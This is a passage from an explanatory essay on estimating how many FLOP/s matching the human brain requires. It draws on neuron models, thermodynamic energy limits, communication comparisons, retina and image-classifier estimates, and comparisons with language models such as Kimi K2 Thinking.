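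But the saving depends on how the program handles time. At one spike a second per input, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike each millisecond. A simple model then needs 11 FLOP per millisecond, for one addition and the function at the cell body. If the program must also update 100 branches every millisecond, at 11 FLOP each, the total rises to 1,111 FLOP, about a hundred times as much. The program could avoid most of this extra computation by updating only the branches that receive a spike, if it had a formula for how the voltage fades in the others that took few FLOP to evaluate.

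In 2017 Jason Moore and colleagues found that spikes in rats' dendrites were five times as frequent as spikes at the cell body during deep sleep, and ten times as frequent while the rats explored. This is good evidence that dendrites do more than pass signals along, but it doesn't measure the FLOP needed to model them. If a cell body fires once a second and its dendrites ten times, and each dendritic spike takes 1,000 FLOP to model, the dendrites add 10,000 FLOP/s, less than an Izhikevich neuron requires. They would add much more if a program needed detailed calculations every millisecond to work out when those spikes occur.

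Human neurons may need larger models than rodent neurons. In work first released in 2024, Ido Aizenbud, Segev and colleagues compared models of rat and human pyramidal neurons using an index of how complex their responses to inputs were, based on how hard each neuron was for an artificial network to imitate. The human neurons scored higher, mainly because of the area and branching of their dendrites and the properties of their NMDA receptors. The index only ranks neurons, so it doesn't show how many FLOP/s either kind needs, let alone how many the brain's tasks need.

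A neuron can be hard to simulate in detail even if what it does requires little computing. For example, the dendrites and cell body of a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seem to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A detailed simulation would have to track currents through the whole cell, while a program that used the formula could calculate the answer directly.

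Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing what a neuron can do by training a living pyramidal neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, because the task normally takes a large artificial network. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### What a coarse measurement hides

Simple models may also succeed partly because experimenters measure neurons too coarsely to see what the models leave out. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) compares this to measuring a coastline. A long ruler skips the bays, so it gives a shorter length than a short ruler does, but neither measurement is wrong.

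Dehghani's main example is an imaginary neuron with two branches and three synapses on each. Every synapse is active (1) or inactive (0) with equal probability, independently of the rest. The probability that the neuron fires is

0.06 + 0.40(x1x2x3 + x4x5x6)

A branch therefore contributes only when all three of its synapses are active. The neuron fires 6 per cent of the time when neither branch contributes, 46 per cent when one does, and 86 per cent when both do.

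Dehghani compares three hypothetical observers of this neuron. The first sees all six synapses. The second sees only a total for each branch, capped at 2 to mimic saturation. The third sees only the average of those two totals at the cell body. For each observer, Dehghani calculates how much information the visible inputs give about whether the neuron fires, and what share of it a simple model can capture by adding up a separate effect for each input, with no interactions.

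| What the observer sees | Information about firing | Share captured by the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Six synapses | 0.157 bits | 55.0% |
| Two branch totals | 0.029 bits | 96.1% |
| One value at the cell body | 0.024 bits | 100% |

The neuron looks simpler at each step because the observer has lost the evidence of its complexity. A branch total of 2 could mean two active synapses or three, and whether the branch contributes depends on which it is. By the last row, 85 per cent of the information is gone. The additive model then captures everything that remains, but only because what remains is a single value, with no other value to interact with.

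Dehghani discusses a recent analysis in which direct relationships between recorded neurons explained more than 90 per cent of the variability in mouse recordings. Dehghani does not dispute the result, but argues that it can't show that the cells themselves work in an equally simple way. This point weakens a common argument for simple models.

The same problem affects tests that compare a model's errors with the variation in a cell's own responses. If experimenters repeat only the branch totals, the exact pattern of active synapses changes between trials, and its effects look like noise. A model could then seem as good as possible while missing most of what determines the response. To rule this out, experimenters would have to repeat the input at every synapse, but Carlsmith reports that nobody can record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once.

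But a neuron with hidden interactions doesn't necessarily take much computation to model. Dehghani's full rule takes only seven FLOP: four multiplications for the two products, an addition to combine them, a multiplication by 0.40 and an addition of 0.06. An additive model of the same six synapses would be wrong, and would need about as many FLOP plus a non-linear function. So evidence that neurons are more complicated than they look is a reason to distrust a simple model, but not by itself a reason to raise the FLOP/s figure.

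### Who has to prove what?

With so little direct evidence, estimates depend heavily on researchers' starting assumptions. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed start with simple models that have worked and add detail only when there is a strong reason to. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before leaving anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulated worm in the OpenWorm project, favours planning for the worst case while so much is unknown.

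Those who prefer simple models can point to artificial neural networks, which do difficult tasks with units that only add up inputs and apply a non-linear function. Several different functions work, which suggests that the exact response of each unit may not matter much. Two experts also argued that the first neurons to evolve probably did something simple, and that human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals.

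Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models, draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which he thinks works by adding complexity. The successes of simple models may also be unrepresentative. Many come from places such as the retina, where researchers know roughly what the cells are for and can control their inputs. Fairly simple models also do well at reproducing the rhythms that a circuit of about 30 neurons produces in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, and very different settings for the cells and synapses give almost the same result. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce its smooth changes between modes of operation.

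The better default depends on what the figure is for. Somebody who wants a figure that is almost certainly high enough should allow for complexity, because an overestimate is still enough. The same caution would mislead somebody trying to predict when machines could first match a brain, since each unnecessary factor of ten makes the predicted date later. Carlsmith wants a best guess, and he rightly objects to treating "we can't rule it out" as evidence for a high figure. He also thinks there are stronger reasons to believe that counts of parts are too high than that they are too low. For example, counting a computer chip's transistors in the same way greatly overstates its speed.

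### Emulating small nervous systems

A working emulation of a whole animal's nervous system would be much better evidence than a default, because researchers could remove one detail at a time and see when the animal's behaviour changed. Larson makes this argument for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A map of their connections has been available since 1986, yet in 2020 he said that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

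A lack of computing power can't explain this. Even if each neuron needed 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, as in Beniaguev and colleagues' network, 302 neurons would need only 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one V100 chip provides. The obstacle is missing data, since a map of connections doesn't show how strong each one is, how each cell responds to its inputs, or how chemical signals change the circuit.

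Progress since then has been partial. In late 2024 a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm, which places detailed models of 136 worm neurons, fewer than half of the total, in a simulated body. It covers one kind of behaviour, in which the body moves towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

The fruit fly provides a stronger test of simple models. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which every neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. By Izhikevich's count, the simplest units of this kind take about 5,000 FLOP/s each, so all the neurons together need less than 10^9 FLOP/s. When the researchers activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues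 modelled part of the fly's visual system. They set the connections from anatomical data and trained the unknown parameters on a motion-detection task. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Both results favour the simple default, because models without dendritic detail made correct predictions about cells they hadn't been fitted to. But neither model emulates a whole fly. The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model are silent unless stimulated, and the model leaves out electrical synapses, neuropeptides and learning. A fly's neurons also differ from the large pyramidal cells used to derive the highest single-neuron figures, so success in flies wouldn't settle whether the default holds for people.

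Models of mammals are much further from that standard. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses, and recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons made while the mouse watched videos. Later that year, researchers in Japan and the United States used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This showed that a computer can run a model that large, but the model did not see, learn or control a body, so researchers can't use it to find out how much of its detail a mouse needs to do those things.

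Data like those from MICrONS could help decide between the two defaults before anyone emulates a mouse. Researchers could build one model of the tissue with simple neurons and another with dendrites, give both the same number of adjustable settings, and test how well each predicts the tissue's response to new videos. If the dendrites made no difference, even for cells whose inputs had been fully mapped, the highest figures would be hard to justify. If the dendrites improved the predictions, researchers could add up the FLOP/s for the dendrite model that achieved this with the least computation.

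## Do energy and communication set limits for any kind of computer?

Converting a count of the brain's parts into a FLOP/s figure requires disputed models. Two other methods start from the energy the brain uses and the information it moves around. Any physical system has both quantities, whether or not it is digital, so a FLOP/s figure derived from them alone would answer the objection directly.

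Some physical limits are too high to help estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-litre, one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, in a state resembling a thermonuclear explosion. A limit based on waste heat is much lower.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist Thomas Landauer) argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0. Two possible states of the cell have become one. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere else. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), a brain or computer can absorb a limited amount of this disorder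 in its own parts, but if it keeps running, it eventually has to push it into its surroundings. It does so as heat, and the minimum for each bit is

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. For a brain, these are the skull and blood, at about 310 K. The minimum is therefore 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. At 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

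The energy limit on erasing information also applies to analogue systems. If a neuron's voltage has 100 equally likely levels that can be distinguished despite noise, resetting the voltage after a spike erases about 6.6 bits (log2 100).

Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22, also for 20 watts at body temperature, because it puts the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives this value if the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) is used instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), so the difference is probably a mistake. It raises the limit by a factor of only 2.3.

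The limit is approximate for other reasons too. The brain spends perhaps 25 to 40 per cent of its energy on housekeeping, such as making proteins, and excluding that energy would reduce the limit to 4 or 5 × 10^21. The physicist David Wolpert points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that Landauer's formula covers only a simple case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature; other cases need other formulas.

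### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits if the machine does not keep the inputs. A computer limited to 7 × 10^21 erasures a second could therefore perform at most 9 × 10^20 of these operations a second. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication in an efficient present-day design, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 a second.

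These limits apply to a digital computer with the brain's power supply, but the brain does not perform FLOPs. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by adding mortar to his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough to build a new one, but only if the old bridge is made of brick rather than steel. Similarly, to convert erasures to FLOP/s, we have to assume that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to replace it.

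In principle, a computer can perform a useful operation without erasing anything. A machine that adds 58 and 23 can keep the 23 along with the answer, 81. It can then recover the 58, so it has lost no information. For a longer calculation, it can copy out the answer and run the steps backwards to clear its memory, which in the simplest version roughly doubles the number of steps. Computer scientists call this reversible computing. Carlsmith reports that almost any calculation seems possible this way, though some dispute remains about how much energy it takes to repeatedly read in data and write out results.

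In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano imagines proteins that directly multiply a list of numbers by a large matrix. For a list of 1,000 numbers and a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a digital program would need about 2 million FLOP. If the multiplication were reversible, the proteins would not have to erase any bits, and Christiano thinks reversible multiplications would be just as useful in a neural network. Landauer's principle alone therefore can't rule out such proteins.

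Some experts nevertheless expect the brain to erase a lot of information. Riedel points out that the brain has to turn the light from trillions of photons into a simple decision, such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or right. Neurons also reset their voltage after every spike. These are good reasons to think the brain erases bits, but they don't show how many FLOP each erasure replaces. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina takes in 36 billion bits a second and passes on only 20 million. Discarding the rest requires at least 10^-10 watts, regardless of how much computation the retina does to select what to keep.

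The assumption that one FLOP is enough can also fail, at least for emulation. Sandberg considers a model that treats each synapse as a separate compartment and simulates it with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. With 8,000 synapses on each of 10^11 neurons, the model needs about 10^21 FLOP/s. Even with 8-bit numbers, an ordinary computer running it would erase at least 7.7 × 10^21 bits a second, slightly more than a whole brain could. Limits on how many bits the brain can erase therefore don't cap the computation needed to simulate it.

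### What nerve signals cost

A stronger argument relies on measured energy use. If every useful operation in the brain uses more than the Landauer minimum, the brain can't perform more than 7 × 10^21 of them a second, whether or not they are reversible.

Cells store usable energy in molecules of ATP. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer minimum for one bit, so supplying 20 watts takes about 2 × 10^20 molecules a second. Peter Lennie estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, which release about 90 billion times the minimum for one bit. Even if a spike's exact timing conveys 10 bits, the energy used per bit is about 9 billion times the minimum.

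Graded signals take less energy, but still far more than the Landauer minimum. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated how much energy blowflies use per bit of visual information. *Brain activity and cognition* gives their result as about 5 × 10^-14 joules, "or equivalently" 10^4 ATP molecules, but that many molecules release only about 10^-15 joules. The smaller amount is over 300,000 times the Landauer minimum and the larger about 17 million times. Carlsmith gives the full range in Laughlin and colleagues' paper as 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum.

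The energy a cell uses per bit also depends on how much information it is sending. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from light-sensitive cells in four species of fly. Maintaining the resting voltage in the dark took about 20 per cent of a cell's maximum energy use, so the cell used less energy per bit in bright light, when it sent more bits. A single figure for energy per bit therefore can't convert a brain's power use into an information rate.

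The brain may use most of its energy for communication rather than computation. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex spends only about 0.1 watts on computation and 35 times as much on long-distance communication. By Landauer's formula, 0.1 watts would allow 3 × 10^19 erasures a second. But these figures depend on what they count as computation and what they count as communication, since a synapse both passes on a signal and adjusts its strength.

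To stay below the Landauer minimum, the brain would need hidden machinery far more efficient than any of these signals. A V100 chip uses about a billion times the minimum for each FLOP. Reversible hardware would have to avoid nearly all this waste, which Christiano explains is difficult. An ordinary computer can spend energy to force a stray component back into the right state, but a reversible one has to work with whatever state the component is in. Brains are also warm and noisy, and they rely on chemicals diffusing through fluid, which always produces waste heat.

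Some biological machinery does come close to the limit. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Christopher Kempes and colleagues, who calculated that cells use only about ten times the minimum energy for each step in assembling a protein. If the brain spent all its power on machinery this efficient, it could carry out about 7 × 10^20 steps a second. That rate would still be within the limit if one FLOP could replace each step.

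Christiano is very confident that a brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would mean that matching the brain takes less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the brain's tasks need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though he admits that the best arguments for this hardly use Landauer's principle. Among the people he consulted, Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, disagreed. He thought some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible and contribute to its computation.

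In another conversation that Open Philanthropy published, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared the limit to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. The limit is far too high to be a good estimate, but Kaplan thinks it helps answer people who say "we really just don't know". If the limit holds, the brain's tasks need far less than the 10^25 or 10^43 FLOP/s estimated for simulating its chemistry or molecules.

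### Is the brain close to a practical limit?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the lowest energy use possible for a machine of its size. Cannell's limit is higher than Landauer's minimum because it adds three other energy requirements, which is why his conclusion seems to contradict the measurements above.

1. **Reliability.** The minimum applies only to a switch that is right half the time or takes forever. Cannell puts the energy for a highly reliable switch at about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum.
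2. **Wiring.** A signal in a wire or axon loses about that much energy for each bit and each nanometre it travels. If a brain has 10^18 nanometres of wiring (a million kilometres) and each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the total is about 1 watt.
3. **Analogue precision.** To multiply with 8-bit precision, a synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, this takes another 0.1 to 1 watt or so.

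The total is between 1 and 3 watts, compared with the 10 to 20 that a brain uses. Cannell concludes that engineers can't make conventional computers vastly more efficient than brains.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics does not require any of this extra energy use. A machine can represent a bit with a large amount of energy and recover most of it when it erases the bit. It can also multiply digitally. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue method. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

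In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed to write "limits for conventional computation", and said that reversible and quantum computers could eventually do better. With that qualification, the claim is reasonable for wires and switches as engineers know how to make them, but it no longer applies to every kind of computer.

Physical efficiency also does not show that a computer uses its operations well. A wasteful program running on an excellent chip uses no more energy per operation than a good program would. Many of the brain's synapses may likewise do work that is redundant or that a better algorithm would avoid. Cannell largely leaves the quality of the brain's software out of the calculation.

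The argument also doesn't give an independent FLOP/s figure. Cannell gets 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second by counting synapses and spikes, then works out how much energy they need. Merkle (1989), in *Brain limits*, starts from energy instead. Spikes travel along insulated axons by jumping between gaps in the insulation. Merkle puts the energy for each jump at 5 × 10^-15 joules, so 10 watts can power 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. Converting that to FLOP/s still requires deciding how many FLOP each jump is worth.

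### Measuring communication

Computers also spend much of their energy moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 65,000 times as much. Cannell calculates that moving 10^15 bits of synaptic weights 3 centimetres across a circuit board, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this because each weight stays at its synapse and only the spikes travel.

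Spikes are easier to count than computations, so some researchers measure communication first and then infer computing power from it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can search a large network by following its links. The page treats each synapse as a link and each spike that crosses it as one traversal:

- low estimate: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes a second = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS
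- high estimate: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes a second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

For comparison, the fastest computer on the benchmark in 2014 reached 0.23 × 10^14.

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers, which averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. Dividing by that ratio gives 1.1 × 10^16 to 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain. The published range, 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17, is slightly lower because it uses the median ratio, 1.9, instead of the mean.

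Counting the spikes that cross synapses does not assume that the brain is digital, but converting that count to FLOP/s relies on data from digital machines. The conversion allows a trillion FLOP/s for every 1.7 billion TEPS, which is 588 FLOP for each spike crossing a synapse. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for passing on the signal, based on models of synapses. The figure of 588 comes from how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in eight supercomputers. If those machines had twice as much arithmetic for the same communication, the estimate for the brain would double.

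Christiano compares a brain with a single V100 chip instead. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of each spike matters to the millisecond, a spike can arrive at any of about 1,000 distinguishable moments, so it conveys about 10 bits. Timing it to the microsecond would only double the number of bits. He uses estimates of the total length of axons and dendrites to put the brain's communication at up to 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons.

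A V100 exceeds both figures. Christiano reasons that if all we know about two computers is that they are comparable in one respect, our best guess is that they are comparable in others. This suggests that a brain may need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But the result depends heavily on which respect one chooses. The table scales the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s in proportion to each of four quantities, using Carlsmith's figures and one byte per synapse for memory.

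| Basis of comparison | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14–10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^17 – 3 × 10^18 |

The highest result is 10 million times the lowest. Using a newer chip would also change the results, even though the brain would be the same. Nvidia's Rubin performs about 2,300 four-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 100 FLOP per byte for the V100. Using Rubin would raise the figure based on short-distance communication from 10^13 to about 2 × 10^14.

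Christiano acknowledges that the ratio has shifted over time, and suggests working out how a good designer would divide resources between communication and computation. He thinks an even split is reasonable in a wide range of cases. But Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex uses 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation. Either evolution faced different trade-offs from a chip designer, or computation in neurons takes so little energy that devoting more to it would bring little benefit. Researchers would still need to know what the neurons compute before they could convert that energy into FLOP/s.

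## What do machines that already do the brain's tasks show?

A functional estimate starts from a machine that already does some of the brain's work. Researchers count the FLOP/s the machine uses, estimate what fraction of the brain does the same work, and divide the first number by the second. If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s and does the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s. The method doesn't require a theory of how neurons compute, and it works equally well whether their signals are digital or analogue. But researchers have to choose which function the program and the brain share, judge whether the program performs it well enough, and find a way to scale the result up to the whole brain.

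### Moravec's retina

The best-known functional estimate uses the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, compares it with the robot vision programs he knew from his own work:

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there.
2. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
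3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^6 × 100 × 10, or 10^9, calculations per second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

This is 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

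The last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain, is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of his own forecasts, Moravec says that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons rather than by volume and got 10^13. With the counts he gives in 1998, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the same method gives 10^12. According to Carlsmith, Moravec came to prefer volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, while Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently for volume to mean much. Scaling by synapses gives up to 10^15. Even with the same estimate for the retina, the choice of scaling factor can therefore change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

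Moravec's list of the retina's functions is also incomplete. The retina adjusts to different light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash does not appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points.

### Predicting the retina's spikes

Later researchers set a stricter standard by training neural networks to predict how the retina's ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, spike in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith uses two of these networks to redo Moravec's calculation.

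In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander retinal ganglion cells. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between a cell's responses to repeated showings. Predicting one cell takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. But nearly all of that computation is in layers that many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would take 10^13 FLOP/s. A 2017 network by Eleanor Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell if the cells share no computation, or 10^14 for the retina.

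Both figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives estimates from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the method.

Carlsmith rightly treats this as weak evidence for a high figure. The researchers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to look for the smallest network that could make them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier uses half as many FLOP/s to label ten colour images of 224 by 224 pixels every second, and it has to detect edges to do so. The single-neuron models in an earlier section shrank enormously once somebody looked for a better design, and these networks might too.

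On the other hand, the retina networks were tested on a narrow range of scenes and did not adapt to changes in light. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections, so even an exact figure for the retina's computing power might give a poor estimate for the whole brain.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Programs that label photographs do something closer to what people mean by seeing, and their internal workings resemble parts of the visual cortex. Units in their early layers respond to lines at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues found that a network trained only to label images predicted 51.6 per cent of the explainable variation in the spiking of monkeys' V1 neurons, while a network trained on recordings of those neurons predicted 49.8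 per cent.

Carlsmith bases an estimate on EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. Given five guesses per image, its guesses include the right label 95 per cent of the time, about as often as a person's do on the same test. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. He then makes three sets of assumptions about how much of the brain does this work and how much more computation a classifier would need to be as good as a person in every respect.

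| Estimate | Share of the brain | Extra computation | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 – 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith admits that he largely made up both sets of assumptions. Some classifiers lost 40 to 45 per cent of their performance on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs designed to remove the regularities that classifiers exploit. A program that also locates each object can need 300 times as much computation as one that only labels the picture, and it is unclear which better matches human vision.

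The share of the brain that does the same task is even harder to estimate. In mice, V1 neurons also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a virtual maze, so no part of the cortex is devoted solely to labeling images. Carlsmith adapts an analogy from Nick Beckstead, who asked a question like "What fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The question may have no answer, not even a cautious-sounding one like "at least a millionth."

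Estimates from other abilities also depend on a guess about how much of the brain a program replaces. Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, took a speech recognition program that needs 10^9 FLOP/s, assumed that it replaces at least 0.1 per cent of the brain, and got at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He got 10^13 FLOP/s from a translation program that needs 10^11 FLOP/s, assuming that it replaces 1 per cent of the brain.

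### Whole tasks instead of parts of the brain

Language models make it possible to drop the scaling factor, because a person who writes a computer program has the whole brain available. If a machine can write the same program as well and as fast, its FLOP/s are enough for that task, and nobody has to decide which neurons took part.

Different tasks may need different programs, so a budget sufficient for everything a brain does only has to cover the most demanding task, not the sum of all tasks. A combination of abilities, such as driving while holding a conversation, counts as one task.

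Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of a language model called Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Stronger open models have followed, but Moonshot published the figures needed to work out what this one costs to run. It has about a trillion parameters, arranged as a "mixture of experts": most of the network consists of separate sections, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. As a result, only 32 billion parameters are active for any one token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

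FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

People speak at about 200 words a minute. At two tokens per word, that is 6.7 tokens a second. The other speeds in the table are round numbers chosen for comparison.

| How the model runs | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at the speed of speech | 6.7 | 4.3 × 10^11 |
| One copy at 100 tokens a second | 100 | 6.4 × 10^12 |
| Eight such copies | 800 | 5.1 × 10^13 |
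| 156 such copies | 15,600 | 10^15 |

The formula omits the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which can exceed the rest of the computation when the text is tens of thousands of tokens long. Even multiplied by ten to allow for this, the second row would be below 10^14.

So one copy of the model uses less than 1% of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, unless it is handling very long texts. The companies with the most capable models don't say how many active parameters those models have. By this formula, a model running at 100 tokens a second would need 5 trillion active parameters, 156 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking has, to reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

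### Speed, repeated attempts and tools

Comparing rates in FLOP/s can mislead when the machine and the person work at different speeds. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 15 times as fast as a person speaking, but it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Comparing the total FLOP used is often clearer. A model with 32 billion active parameters uses about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP to write 20,000 tokens, which takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens a second. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it does the same amount of computation in 1.3 seconds.

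Carlsmith's definition of a sufficient budget requires the machine to finish as quickly as the person. For a task that takes an expert an hour, 10^15 FLOP/s allows 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, enough for about 56 million tokens. One copy of the model writing 100 tokens a second produces only 360,000 in that time. The rest of the budget could run other copies, but they help only if the task can be divided or several attempts are better than one.

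Moonshot's own tests show how much such extras can matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 24 per cent unaided and 45 per cent when it could search the web and run programs. Combining eight parallel attempts raised the score to 51 per cent. A computing budget for the 51 per cent performance must therefore include all eight attempts. Later models score higher, but their budgets must also include every attempt used.

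The computation that tools contribute is harder to count. Running a short program or a web search adds few FLOP, but a search also draws on text that other people wrote and an index that other machines built. A person answering the same questions in a library has similar help. In a fair comparison, both the model and the person have tools, or neither does, so a model's score with search tools is weak evidence of how it compares with somebody working from memory.

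### What machines do now, and what is missing

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown very quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from early 2026, measurements by the evaluation group METR showed that models had mastered most tasks that take people seconds, were making progress on those that take hours, and could almost complete those that take a full day. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Machines can therefore often do the first of Carlsmith's examples, solving a complex software problem within an hour.

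If a machine can do one of the brain's tasks, its computing power is enough for that task, at the standard and speed tested, but less might also be enough. A failure doesn't show that a machine has too little computing power, because the model might lack the right training, and another program with the same FLOP/s might succeed.

Some of the largest gaps between AI models and people are in learning. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what AI engineers could still take from biology, points out that people can use new information as soon as they get it, whereas AI models mostly learn in a separate training phase. The review adds that AI models have limited long-term learning, that they have trouble with unpredictable physical environments, and that their good test scores don't always carry over to real work.

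People also learn from much less data than language models do. Moonshot trained the base version of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 8 trillion words. Somebody who heard 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear 1.4 billion words in 20 years, less than a five-thousandth as many. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution built into the brain. Even so, if a program trained this way runs on 10^13 FLOP/s, that doesn't show that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to learn as a person does.

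Physical skills are another gap in the evidence. Carlsmith mentions neurosurgery and calligraphy as tasks that may rely heavily on the cerebellum, which holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. A language model that describes an operation perfectly provides no evidence about the computation needed to guide the scalpel. Success at writing software can't establish that the same amount of computation would be enough for everything a brain does, although it might be.

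### Energy per word and ten bits per second

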